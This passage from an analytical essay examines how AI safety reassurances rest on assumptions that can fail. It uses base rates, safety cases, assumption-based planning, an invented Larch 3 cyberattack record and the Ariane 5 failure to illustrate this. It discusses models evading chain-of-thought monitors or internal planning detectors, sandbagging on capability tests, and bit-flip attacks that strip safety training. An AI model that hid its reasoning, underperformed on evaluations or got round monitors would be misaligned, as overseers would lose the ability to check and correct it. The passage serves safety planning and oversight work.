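| Chain of thought (2024) | 2 years | 60% |

The right date depends on which property the reassurance relies on. It is 1967 for an argument about every multi-layer network, and 2024 for one about the way current models use a chain of thought. If these percentages replace the 20% in the monitor example, the total risk ranges from about 0.6% to 6%. Even the lowest figure is about six times the risk that the company stated.

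Using only the latest change also ignores how often changes happen. Sevilla and Erdil (2022) give a more general formula in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*. If there have been S events in T years, counting from the first, the chance of no further event in the next t years is (1 + t/T)^(−S). With deep learning and the transformer as the only two events since 2010, the chance of another within three years is 29%. Adding chatbots and chain of thought raises it to 50%, so a forecaster has to decide how big a change must be to count.

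### Where the rule goes wrong

The astrophysicist Richard Gott applied this rule to the Berlin Wall, Broadway plays and the human species. The physicist Carlton Caves thinks people use it far too freely, and argues in *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008) that it is suitable only when we know nothing about how long such things usually last. In 1999 he collected the ages of 24 dogs and offered Gott a $1,000 bet on each of the six oldest, all over ten, that it would not live to twice its age. Gott's rule gave each dog an even chance of doing so, and Caves offered him odds of two to one. Gott declined, and Caves would have won all six bets.

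Nobody has a table of lifespans for AI paradigms, but other information is relevant. Alexander considers the possibility that the easy discoveries have already been made, but he thinks the rapid growth in the number of researchers more than compensates, especially once AI systems contribute, and he treats the rule as an upper bound on the wait. Sevilla and Erdil warn that their formula can err in the opposite direction. It in effect adds an imaginary event to the record, so it exaggerates the chance of something that other evidence suggests will take a long time, particularly when the record is short. Nine years is a short record, so both errors are possible here.

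As Caves says, watching the thing itself is usually more useful than refining a prior estimate. For example, Cursor already updates its model's weights every few hours, so we don't need Lindy's Law to infer that a company might stop keeping weights fixed for long periods.

Alexander's 25% is the chance of a change as important as the transformer, not the chance that such a change produces AGI. The next paradigm might have a serious limit of its own. But many reassurances can fail without a new paradigm. MAKER completed a million steps with an old, cheap model by changing only how the model was used.

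Strong evidence that language models have reached a limit can also be a reason to expect companies to move to something else. Alexander expects companies to avoid risky alternatives while bigger language models keep getting better, and to try the proposals they already have if progress stops. If he is right, better support for premise 1 weakens the coverage assumption. But companies may take a long time to find an alternative that works. After symbolic AI disappointed its funders in the early 1970s, deep learning took almost 40 years to replace it.

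### Whether "another design might do it" is too easy

Anyone can answer any reassurance by saying that another design might succeed. Ord and colleagues discuss a version of this problem. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world, so their method might appear to prohibit it. They reply that no plausible mechanism connects the pencil with the catastrophe, and that not dropping it seems just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel out.

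*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper about AI risk, replies that the objection is about tiny probabilities, while the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. This will not persuade people who accept the reassurance, because they think those probabilities are too high. Asking for a mechanism is more useful, because both sides can examine it.

A critic who wants a high estimate for P(¬A) should therefore name an alternative and describe a route to it. Szilard did both for nuclear energy when he proposed a neutron chain reaction and searched for an element that would sustain one. H. H. Sheldon said only that physicists had not finished discovering new principles. He was also right, but his argument gives little support for a high estimate, because it could equally be used to defend a perpetual motion machine.

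Routes differ in how much work remains. Models that reason without text already exist, so a company could use the method in its next product if the method proved worthwhile. The brain-like AI that Byrnes expects may be more consequential, but building it would require discoveries that nobody has made.

Unnamed alternatives deserve some weight. Rutherford's conclusion was too broad even before Szilard thought of the chain reaction, although nobody could yet have explained why. A base rate such as Alexander's is a reasonable allowance for ideas that nobody has had. The estimate should be higher when a named alternative has a credible route, and lower if attempts along that route repeatedly fail.

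### Counting the dismissals that held

Rutherford's dismissal of atomic power as "moonshine" is famous because events contradicted it. People who collect such failures seldom collect the dismissals that turned out to be right, so their lists can't show how often dismissals fail. Ten failures out of 12 dismissals would be a good reason to distrust the next one, but ten out of 1,000 would not.

A reader who saw only a list of failed dismissals might conclude that AI always arrives sooner than people expect. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous catalogue of forecasts that were too optimistic about AI, might lead a reader who saw nothing else to conclude the reverse. It includes Herbert Simon's 1965 prediction that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, and Minsky's 1970 prediction that a machine would have the general intelligence of an average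 person within three to eight years.

A fair count has to include dismissals that held up as well as those that failed. Aston was right that nuclear energy would not detonate the oceans, and Rutherford was right about proton beams. The claims also need deadlines, because events can refute "AI will never do this" but can never confirm it. If someone collected 18 dated dismissals before knowing the results, and four of them failed, the ordinary form of Laplace's rule would put the chance that a similar one fails at (4 + 1)/(18 + 2), or 25%. Without such a collection, the famous cases show that a respected argument can fail, but they can't be used to estimate P(¬A).

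Forecasting surveys come closer to a fair count because they record predictions before anyone knows the outcome. The writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with events in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). He found that the public and superforecasters, people with excellent records in predicting world events, had underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd himself had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September.

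The largest errors were in forecasts about new mathematics. In a December 2024 survey that Todd cites, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem of the kind on the Millennium Prize list, seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a forecasting project in which Todd took part, reported a median estimate of a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help solve one, by 2040. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd had put the chance of a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%.

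Most forecasters expected little effect on employment or economic output by this point, and Todd finds that they were right. His own forecast of AI companies' revenue may prove too high.

Other reviews of AI forecasts have been more favourable. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that median forecasts for that year were mostly close, although AI did 20 percentage points better than expected on a test of hacking skills. Its forecasters expected a FrontierMath score of 40% by the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7%. Todd's group had forecast a much lower score on the same benchmark. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed a survey of 352 AI researchers six years later and judged that their forecasts as a whole had been about right.

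Todd's results are good evidence that many people were too slow to expect new capabilities over one 18-month period. But the misses are not independent. Todd attributes many of his own to having half expected progress, which sped up in 2024, to slow down again. One continuing trend can make dozens of forecasts wrong at once, and the next 18 months could produce errors in the other direction.

The scores are also weak evidence of how often coverage assumptions fail. Most of these forecasts were about when AI would reach a certain level, not whether a particular design could. Todd credits the progress to four methods that developers were already using in early 2025, including reinforcement learning and agents, so the forecasts would have been too low even without a change of paradigm. A high score in mathematics also doesn't show that the system will cause harm. The results are a reason to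 be less confident that AI will not do some task within the next few years, but not to change the 10% in the monitor example, which is the risk of disaster once the AI's reasoning becomes unreadable.

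## Recording a reassurance with its assumptions

An estimated chance of failure is useful only to people who know which assumption it refers to. RAND's *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), a summary of a book on planning, traces many unwelcome surprises to assumptions that an organisation's leaders did not expect to fail or had "forgotten" they were making. AI developers can also forget their assumptions, because the people who tested a model may have moved to other work by the time a colleague changes the product. A written record lets the colleague check what the test result depended on.

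A usable record contains:

- the claim, in words precise enough that a test could contradict it
- the covered class
- the kind of support, which may be a proof, a conditional proof, an experiment or an absence of evidence
- each assumption, with the level at which it could fail, such as hardware, weights or tools
- the estimated chance that each assumption fails before a stated date
- an observable sign that it has failed
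- the person or team who watches for that sign
- what the organisation will do if the sign appears

Where to look for flaws in a reassurance depends on the kind of support it has. Minsky and Papert's result about parity is a proof, so the main doubt is whether a given system belongs to the covered class. Alman and Song's lower bound for attention is a conditional proof, so it also depends on an unproved conjecture, which the record should list as an assumption. Researchers who had listed the Exponential Time Hypothesis this way would have known at once which results to re-examine in October 2026. An experiment, such as a test of whether a model resorts to blackmail, supports a claim about situations like the ones in the test. "Nobody has reported this in a released product" is an absence of evidence, and its value depends on how hard people have looked.

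The UK Ministry of Defence uses a similar ranking. In its procedure *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (ASEMS, 2024), arguments whose conclusions are already implicit in the evidence come first, then those that extrapolate from the evidence, and last those that rely on expert opinion or custom.

### Load-bearing and vulnerable assumptions

Much of this format comes from military planning. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes a method developed at RAND for the US Army, which was trying to plan up to 30 years ahead as the Cold War ended. The method is to take an existing plan and identify what the planners have taken for granted. An assumption is load-bearing if the plan would have to change a great deal without it. It is vulnerable if some plausible event could make it false within the period the plan covers. Planners have to fix this period first,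 because almost any assumption could fail eventually.

An assumption can be load-bearing even if it doesn't concern the most important subject. The Army assumed that it would fight alongside allies and had spent a lot of money preparing to do so, but its operations would have been much the same without them. Its assumption that its long-range weapons would work was load-bearing, because the plan would have been in serious trouble if they had failed.

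When an assumption is both load-bearing and vulnerable, planners can choose a signpost, which is an event or threshold that shows the assumption is weakening. They can also take a shaping action, which makes the assumption less likely to fail, or a hedging action, which prepares for its failure. Dewar's later book, *Assumption-Based Planning*, gives the example of someone who plans to drive to a restaurant in an unreliable car. Having the car repaired is a shaping action, and arranging to borrow a neighbour's car is a hedging action. For a company that monitors its agents' written reasoning, a rise in a model's opaque serial depth could be a signpost. Agreeing with competitors to keep using architectures that reason in text would be a shaping action, and limiting the agents' access to money and passwords would be a hedging action.

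The evidence that the method works comes mostly from the people who developed it. Dewar reports that it typically uncovers at least one or two unstated assumptions that the plan depends on and that could plausibly fail. In late 2000, for example, his team pointed out to a manufacturing company that its plans seemed to assume the economic boom would continue. The market fell before the company had fully considered the possibility that it would not. Dewar and colleagues accept that no short-term test can prove the value of a planning method. Their examples are good evidence that planners overlook assumptions, but weaker evidence that finding those assumptions helps organisations do better.

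### Claims, arguments and evidence

The other source for the format is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and builders of aircraft, railways and medical equipment have since adopted them.

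A safety case connects each claim to its evidence through an argument. If the claim is that a model cannot break into computer networks, the evidence might be 200 failed attempts. The argument has to explain why those failures are a reason to expect failure elsewhere, so the coverage assumption belongs in the argument. A good case also records possible defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the claim, the argument or the evidence. Under the ASEMS procedure, people should keep trying to refute a safety case for as long as the system is in use. The procedure also suggests listing the assumptions separately, so that specialists can review them well before anyone writes the main report.

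Feakins and colleagues argue that AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" but left out much of the practice. In older industries, work on the safety case starts with the design and continues until the system goes out of use. AI safety cases mostly justify a release by testing a finished model. They point out that an aircraft engine is safe to use because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and that passing the tests is only part of the case. They also warn of "paper safety", in which a document serves only to rubber-stamp a decision.

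Their criticism applies directly to coverage assumptions. They suggest, for example, that managers should consider the risks of an architecture with less readable reasoning before anyone builds it, while the design is still easy to change. The comparison with engines is limited, though. Engineers can usually explain how a design decision makes an engine safer, but nobody can yet do this for most of a language model's behaviour, so AI developers have to rely more on tests. Feakins and colleagues also outline a fuller safety case for an AI that might deceive its developers, but they leave the key results as "X%". Their outline shows how to organise such an argument but doesn't supply the evidence for it.

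The European Union already asks for part of this record. Developers who sign the safety chapter of its code for general-purpose AI, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), agree to report the foreseeable conditions under which their justification for a release would no longer hold, explain their assumptions about how people will use the model, and assign responsibility for managing the risks. The required contents do not include an estimate of how likely each assumption is to fail. Signing is voluntary, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains, and developers can use other means to show that they comply with the law.

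### A worked record

Suppose a company wants to sell access to a model called Larch 3 and is relying on the claim that the model cannot break into a corporate network unaided. The model and all the figures here are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Larch 3 cannot break into a small company's network and copy a marked file unless a person helps it after the first instruction |
| Decision that relies on it | Selling access to Larch 3 until December 2027 |
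| Covered class | One agent running the released weights, with no memory of earlier attempts |
| Tools | A command line, a web browser and standard security-testing programs |
| Computing budget | 20 million tokens and 24 hours for each attempt |
| Prompting effort | Two engineers spent three weeks improving the prompts and the surrounding program on practice networks, but did not retrain the model |
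| Support | Experiment: no success in 200 attempts, 20 on each of 10 simulated networks |
| Evidence against the claim | Larch completed five of the seven stages on two networks. On one of them, after a single hint from a tester, it completed all seven in 3 of 20 further attempts |

The entries for tools, budget and prompting reflect the Code's rules on testing. As Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) sets out, signatories should use methods that match the abilities of likely attackers, for example by adjusting the computing budget, the tools, the prompts or the model's training. The second half of the record covers the assumptions:

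| Assumption | Level | Chance it fails by December 2027 | Sign of failure | Who watches | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better prompts or programs would not make Larch succeed | Tools | 20% | An outside tester gets past the fifth stage without a hint | External testing team | Repeat the tests with the new method |
| Attackers will not spend much more on each attempt | Deployment | 25% | An account uses more than 20 million tokens on one target | Usage team | Suspend the account and test a budget ten times as large |
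| Attackers can use only the tested weights | Weights | 10% | A new version, a retraining service or a leak | Security manager | Test any new version or service before launch; after a leak, withdraw the claim |
| Agents work alone | Deployment | 30% | The product team plans to let agents share work | Product manager | Test groups of agents before launch |
| Real networks are no easier to enter than the simulated ones | Deployment | 15% | Larch enters a real network | Incident team | Withdraw the claim and restrict security tools |
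| Larch did its best in the tests | Training method | 5% | Its score jumps after brief training on practice networks | Alignment team | Discard the results and test again |

The number of attempts matters because the evidence does not establish "cannot". If Larch succeeded in 1.5% of attempts, it would have about a 5% chance of failing 200 times in a row. At a success rate of 0.1%, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success. These calculations treat every attempt as independent. If success depends mainly on the network, the company has in effect tested only ten cases. A model that could enter a quarter of all such networks would have a 6% chance of entering none of the ten.

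The assumptions also look safer one at a time than they do together. If they fail independently, the chance that at least one fails before December 2027 is

1 − (0.80 × 0.75 × 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.85 × 0.95) = 0.69

or 69%. If they tend to fail together, the chance could be as low as 30%, the figure for the most vulnerable of them. Larch may still be unable to do the task after one of them fails, but the company will no longer have good evidence of that. It should therefore budget for repeating at least some of the tests within the year.

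### A bad record of the same claim

The company might instead have written this:

> Larch 3 cannot carry out cyberattacks. Extensive expert testing found no dangerous capability. Risk: low. Approved for release.

The first sentence leaves out "unaided", and with it the most worrying result, that one hint was enough for Larch to complete an attack. A customer with some knowledge of security could supply that hint. The second sentence gives no computing budget, so a reader cannot tell whether the testers gave up after an hour or a month. "Low" could mean 1% or one in a million, so nobody can later compare it with what happened. The record also doesn't state its assumptions. If the company lets Larch agents work in teams a year later, a product manager who checks the record will find nothing that looks out of date.

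Published safety cases can have similar gaps. Feakins and colleagues found a safety case on cyberattacks that cites evidence for the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" but gives no argument connecting the two. Without that argument, readers can't judge whether the evidence covers the systems people will use.

### How much detail is worth the cost

Filling in a record like the first one would take several people a few days, on top of the tests. That is reasonable for a decision to release a powerful model, but too much for every remark a researcher makes about what AI cannot do. Under the ASEMS procedure, a safety case can range from a few pages for low-risk equipment to the extensive documents that a nuclear licence requires. The definition of a load-bearing assumption suggests a similar rule for reassurances. If nobody would act differently on learning that a reassurance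 was false, a sentence or two about it is enough.

When a list of assumptions is too long, Dewar and colleagues rank them by risk, which is roughly the importance of an assumption multiplied by its chance of failing. For Larch, importance can be the chance that the model could do the task if the assumption failed:

| Assumption | Chance it fails | Chance Larch could then do the task | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
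| Better prompts would not help | 20% | 30% | 6% |
| Only the tested weights are available | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| Agents work alone | 30% | 10% | 3% |
| Real networks are no easier | 15% | 20% | 3% |
| Attackers will not spend much more | 25% | 10% | 2.5% |
| Larch did its best | 5% | 40% | 2% |

The assumption about weights is only the fifth most likely to fail, but it comes second in this ranking because an attacker who can retrain Larch could probably teach it the missing stages. The figures are guesses, so small differences between them mean little. A company can confirm automatically that it is still serving the same weights, so that check is worth doing wherever the assumption ranks.

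Dewar and colleagues advise against shortening the list too early, although they concede that 2,000 assumptions would be too many. They want an organisation's leaders to make or authorise any removal, because the planners' role is to identify threats to the plan, while leaders decide which recommendations to adopt. Their experience in the 1980s and 1990s supports this caution, because the collapse of the Soviet threat in Europe had once seemed unlikely enough to leave off a list.

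### Assumptions that nobody lists

These precautions cover only the assumptions that somebody has thought of. *Management of Substrate-Sensitive AI Capabilities (MoSSAIC)*, the summary of a research project, describes a "substrate-flexible risk", in which researchers' understanding of particular mechanisms inside a neural network fails as AI becomes more capable. "Substrate" here means the layers beneath the one a person is working on, which that person usually takes for granted. For example, a researcher who studies a model's weights rarely thinks about the chips or software that run the model. If safety methods depend on layers that their users do not notice, the most important assumption may never be recorded.

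They give the example of a detector that finds signs of planning inside a model. If a developer connects the model to an external memory, the system may keep its plans there and the detector may miss them, even though the model has not changed. They also worry about new architectures, including ones that AI systems design, and about a model that rearranges its internal workings to avoid detection.

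The number format used to store the weights is an easily overlooked layer. Developers typically train models with 16-bit numbers, and companies often convert these to 8 or 4 bits to save memory. In 2024 Coalson and colleagues showed that changing fewer than 25 bits in memory could strip a 16-bit language model of its safety training. Zahran and colleagues tried similar attacks on other formats in 2025. With a limit of 25 bits, the attacks succeeded less than 20% of the time against one 8-bit format, but 4-bit models were almost as easy to break as 16-bit ones. The Larch record omits this layer, because "the released weights" does not specify a format.

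RAND's work for the Army also supports the objection. Dewar and colleagues found 23 assumptions behind the Army's plan, eight of them unstated. Of the examples they published, only the unstated ones were arguably load-bearing. They accept that planners can never know when a list of assumptions is complete.

But an assumption that one person overlooks may be obvious to another. An engineer who converts models to 4 bits would probably notice the gap in the Larch record immediately, so the company should ask someone who works at each level to review it. Dewar and colleagues found that outsiders can be better than insiders at imagining what might change. They asked 16 experts to imagine waking after 30 years asleep and having to work out what the Army now did by asking ten yes-or-no questions about the world. Their questions showed which changes they thought would matter. A developer could run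 the same exercise with specialists, asking them to decide whether to trust the Larch record.

Testers can also find an assumption without naming it first, by changing the implementation and repeating the test. In 1996 Adrian Thompson used an evolutionary program to design a circuit that could tell two tones apart. Some parts of the circuit were essential even though they were not connected to the path from input to output, because the design exploited electromagnetic effects between neighbouring parts. Someone reading the wiring diagram would have thought these parts were useless, but removing them would have revealed that the circuit needed them. The company could repeat some of its tests with 4-bit weights, different chips and another team's agent program. Matching results would be some evidence that unlisted details at those levels do not matter.

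The record can also include a seventh assumption, that nothing important is missing from the list. Giving this a 10% chance of failure would raise the 69% to 73%. The company would not learn what to watch for, but it would no longer treat the list as complete.

MoSSAIC proposes a more ambitious remedy called live theory. At present, a researcher might write one formal definition of deception, and specialists would spend months adapting it to each new architecture. Under live theory, the researcher would describe the idea informally, and AI mathematics assistants would turn the description into a separate formal definition for each kind of system. MoSSAIC compares this to replacing a form letter to guests, in which only the name changes, with instructions that an AI uses to write each guest a different letter.

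The proposal addresses a real problem. Researchers had to modify their tools for studying transformers before applying them to Mamba, which uses a running summary in place of attention. Faster translation would shorten the period in which a new design has no working safety methods. But checking that each new definition still captured what the researcher meant by deception could require much of the expert work that live theory is supposed to save. The project's members acknowledge that many parts of the proposal are speculative.

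Live theory also depends on an assumption about how creative AI will be. Sahil, who originated the idea, expects a short period in which AI is cheap and fast but "only mildly creative", with people supplying the insights and AI adapting them. The Claude model that helped refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis already seems more than mildly creative. Sahil could reply that solving a known problem is different from judging which ideas matter, and a more capable AI might also be a better translator. But the MoSSAIC researchers worry about AI that can disguise its own workings, and people would find it harder to check such an AI's translations.

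## Deciding when to reopen the question and which evidence still counts

A written record is useful only if somebody returns to it when the system changes. The first flight of Ariane 5 showed that even careful engineers can miss the need to do this when the evidence is old and has always been reliable.

### Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996 Ariane 5, Europe's successor to the Ariane 4 rocket, veered off course about 37 seconds into its first flight, broke up and exploded. The official inquiry's report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), traced the failure to navigation software reused almost unchanged from Ariane 4.

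One part of this software aligned the sensors before launch. It calculated a 64-bit number that depended on the rocket's horizontal speed, then converted it to a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Converting a larger number causes an error.

The engineers had found seven variables that could cause this kind of error, and they protected four. To limit the computer's workload, they left the other three unprotected, including the one that depended on horizontal speed. They had concluded that these three values were either physically limited or far below the maximum. But Ariane 5 reached a much higher horizontal speed early in its flight than Ariane 4 did, and the value that depended on it exceeded the maximum.

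The specification required the navigation unit to shut down after any such error, as if its hardware had failed. The backup unit ran the same software and had shut down a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then read the failed unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go. The calculation that caused the error had no purpose after lift-off. Engineers had kept it running past that point so that earlier Ariane rockets could restart a countdown quickly after a late hold, which they did once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and didn't need it.

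In the two-premise form, premise 1 was that the number stays within range on an Ariane 4 flight, and the coverage assumption was that Ariane 5 would fly in much the same way. Nobody tested that assumption, because the project partners had agreed to leave the new trajectory out of the unit's specification. A ground test with simulated flight signals would have exposed the error. The partners had planned to include the real units in simulations of the whole flight but dropped the plan in 1992. Lions accepts that their technical reasons were valid, but finds "a definite risk" in assuming that use on Ariane 4 had validated the equipment.

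Some of the old evidence still applied to the new rocket. The supplier had tested the units in harsher environmental conditions than those expected on Ariane 5, and the new trajectory gave no reason to doubt those results. Lions thought every mission-critical device should come with a statement of the limits its design imposes. With that statement, an engineer could have compared the limit on horizontal speed with the new trajectory and seen which conclusion no longer held.

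### Dates, computing power, capability and design

A reopening condition is an observable event, fixed in advance, that requires people to re-examine a reassurance. The simplest is a date. Anyone can check it, and it gives reviewers a chance to notice changes that nobody thought to list. But a fixed date doesn't adjust to how much has changed. At Cursor's pace, a company that held a review every six months could release more than 800 versions of its model between reviews.

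Conditions based on computing power usually refer to effective compute, which combines training computation with gains from more efficient training methods. If a developer triples both computation and efficiency each year, effective compute grows ninefold a year, and a fourfold increase takes about seven and a half months. These conditions can apply during training, before anyone uses the model, but they miss improvements that need no further training, such as MAKER's voting.

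Measured capability is closer to what people are worried about, but someone has to decide when to measure it, so this condition depends on one of the others. The result also depends on how hard the testers try. Anthropic's public log of changes to its safety policy (2026) includes a 2024 review that found some of the company's tests had left out basic techniques, such as prompting the model to write a chain of thought. And a system can become more dangerous without becoming more capable, for example if memories of harmless work make an agent less likely to refuse harmful requests.

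Reopening the question when the design changes would have caught the Ariane 5 problem, and a company can apply this condition before it builds anything. It misses dangers that grow while the design stays the same, such as those from more training or a new method of attack. It also requires staff to judge in advance which changes matter, because they would never finish reviewing every change. The Ariane partners knew about the new trajectory but judged that the unit's specification did not need to include it.

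It therefore makes sense to use design changes to decide which results to check, use capability tests to check them, and set a review date in case nothing else prompts a review. Computing power is most useful as an early warning during training.

### The developers' own rules

Three leading developers have published frameworks that set out when they will test their models or report on them again: Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. All three started with fixed multiples of effective compute, and all three have since dropped them:

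| Framework | What leads to new tests or a new report |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2023 | Effective compute more than doubles, or there is a major algorithmic breakthrough |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A new frontier model; a substantially more capable agent; a significant change in how people can use a model, such as releasing its weights; an update with an unexpectedly large gain in capability |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Effective compute grows sixfold, or three months of fine-tuning progress |
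| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | A new frontier model, or a later version with meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Effective compute grows fourfold, or six months of improvements made after training |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Three to six months pass; the public release of a model significantly more capable than any whose risks Anthropic has publicly analysed; an internal model that could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research |

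Anthropic had some good reasons to move away from strict numbers. Its first policy required tests every three months, and it found that testing so often made teams test less thoroughly. But outsiders can check a number more easily than "significantly more capable", which depends on the company's judgement.

None of the current rules mentions architecture. A new architecture normally means a new model, which these companies would test anyway, but the rules do not require them to look for older arguments that the new architecture has undermined. A company could test a model that reasons without text, find it no more capable than the last one, and keep relying on a monitor that reads text. Anthropic's rule for internal models could apply here, because it refers to risk as well as capability, but only if someone there recognised that the risk had increased.

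OpenAI's response to its Astra model shows a capability condition working. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity in its safety framework. A model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. After more tests, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, that Astra did meet the threshold. By announcing the possibility before confirming it, OpenAI avoided treating a lack of proof of danger as a reason to do nothing. OpenAI was also rewriting the framework, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, so the April 2025 rules may not last.

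### "Similarly safe or safer"

The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice has a more explicit rule about applying evidence from one model to another. The version published in July 2025 lets a developer treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for a particular risk. The reference model must have gone through the Code's full assessment or have been on the market before the Code was published. The developer must also know enough about the reference model, including its architecture and safety measures, and have no good reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

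The new model then has to meet further conditions:

- The developer does not foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences.
- The developer knows of no difference in architecture, capabilities, behavioural tendencies, access to tools or safety measures that it could reasonably expect to increase the risk.

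A model that qualifies does not need independent external evaluations for that risk. This exemption is reasonable when a company releases a slightly smaller copy of a model it has already tested. The mention of architecture in the third condition is important because the second condition alone would exempt a model that scores the same but less of whose reasoning is visible.

But the third condition covers only differences that the developer knows about and expects to matter. Ariane's engineers would have met a condition like this, because they knew that the trajectory had changed but did not expect the change to affect the number. A stricter rule would require the developer to list each known difference and explain why it does not affect the earlier evidence. The Code provides for a review at least every two years, and a review could add this rule.

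### Dynamic safety cases

Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues proposed in *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) using software to help keep a safety case up to date. They took the idea from makers of self-driving cars, who tie claims to safety performance indicators. An indicator is a measurement with a threshold, and crossing the threshold counts as evidence against a specific claim.

One assumption in the Larch 3 record was that better prompts would not make the model succeed. Its indicator would be the furthest stage of an attack that any outside tester has reached with the model without giving it a hint. If a tester reaches the sixth stage, the software marks the assumption and every claim that depends on it as unsupported, including the claim that the model is safe to sell. It then alerts the people responsible, who decide whether to repeat the tests, add safeguards or restrict access.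 The threshold is the sixth stage rather than the seventh so that the company gets a warning before anyone completes an attack.

Cârlan and colleagues demonstrated the method only on a template for an AI safety case about cyberattacks, so it remains a proposal that has not been shown to work in practice. They also stress that the first version of the argument has to be sound. If nobody has recorded the assumption that the model reasons in text, that assumption will have no indicator.

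False alarms are a practical problem. If each of six indicators has a 1% chance of a false alarm in any week, the company will get about three false alarms a year. That is manageable, but 200 such indicators would produce about two a week, and staff would probably start to dismiss the alarms.

Anthropic now follows a slower, manual version of this practice. It has promised that when a risk report describes a safety measure, it will either keep to that description or track and report noteworthy deviations. This at least connects changes in a safety measure to the argument that relied on it, although the public may have to wait months for the next report.

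### A worked example

Suppose the company has five pieces of evidence about Larch 3: it failed in all 200 network attacks, it refused 99% of harmful requests in ordinary chats, a monitor that reads its chain of thought caught 95% of staged sabotage attempts, a spending limit held in every test, and a theorem bounds how much sequential work the model can do in one forward pass. The company then makes four changes, one after another.

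A result still counts if it did not depend on anything that changed. If the test still measures the right thing but could now give a different answer, it needs to be rerun. If the reasoning that made the result reassuring no longer applies, the result no longer counts, and passing the same test again would not be reassuring either.

| Change | Results that stand | Results to rerun | Results that are void |
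|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times as much reasoning time | The limit on one forward pass; the spending limit; refusals in chats that do not use the extra time | Network attacks, with the larger budget; the monitor, on much longer chains of thought | None |
| New tools: email and a program that finds software flaws | The limit on one forward pass; the spending limit, if no new tool can make payments | Network attacks; refusals, in tasks that use the tools; the monitor | Any claim that Larch cannot do something because it lacks the means, such as tricking staff by email |
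| Memory that lasts between sessions | The limit on one forward pass; the spending limit, if it applies across sessions | Network attacks, with notes from earlier attempts; refusals, with a memory full of ordinary work; the monitor, which should also read the notes | Any estimate that treats repeated attacks as independent |
| A new architecture that reasons without text | The spending limit, because software outside the model enforces it | Network attacks and refusals, because the new architecture also has new weights | The monitor's 95%; the theorem, as a limit on what the model can work out without writing it down |

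The monitor's score becomes void only in the last row. Larch might still write down its plans even if it didn't need to, so the monitor might again catch 95% of staged sabotage. But the company trusted the monitor on unstaged cases because it could argue that long planning has to appear in the text, and that argument would no longer hold.

The spending limit still counts after every change, provided certain conditions hold, because it does not depend on how Larch reasons. Controls outside the model therefore save work when designs change quickly. But someone has to check each condition, since a tool that can make payments could bypass the limit.

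When a system changes, the company should not count old results as attempts by the new system. If it gives Larch new tools and runs 30 more attacks, all of which fail, it has 230 failures in total. If all 230 came from the same system, they would be good evidence that the success rate is below about 1.3%. But only 30 used the new tools, and those show only that the rate is probably below about 10%. The 200 earlier failures still suggest that the task is hard for Larch.

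A developer that tests each change separately can miss a danger that appears only when changes are combined, such as an agent that uses its extra reasoning time to study notes from failed attacks. Four changes give 16 possible combinations, which is too many to test fully, but the developer should at least test the combination it plans to sell.

Evidence from earlier models can reasonably support a conclusion about current ones if it is not the only support. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* argues that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in its current models partly because of its experience with earlier ones. It also relies on separate arguments about how Anthropic trained the current models and on a new assessment of their behaviour. The report lists sudden changes in capabilities and tendencies with scale as a possibility, which is the most obvious way the evidence from earlier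 models could fail.

### How reopening conditions fail

A condition has no effect if nobody checks it. The Ariane partners had agreed on their assumption about horizontal speed, but the source code gave no justification for it, and the volume of documentation made it hard for outside reviewers to find. A reorganisation can also leave a condition unchecked. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*. Whichever account is right, a company that reorganises has to make sure someone still checks each condition.

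Outside checks help if they cover the right things. Anthropic has committed to commissioning a review of its compliance about once a year, but the review focuses on whether the company followed its procedures rather than whether its conclusions were right. Anthropic also logged that it once completed a set of tests three days late. The lapse was trivial, but the company responded partly by extending the testing interval from three months to six.

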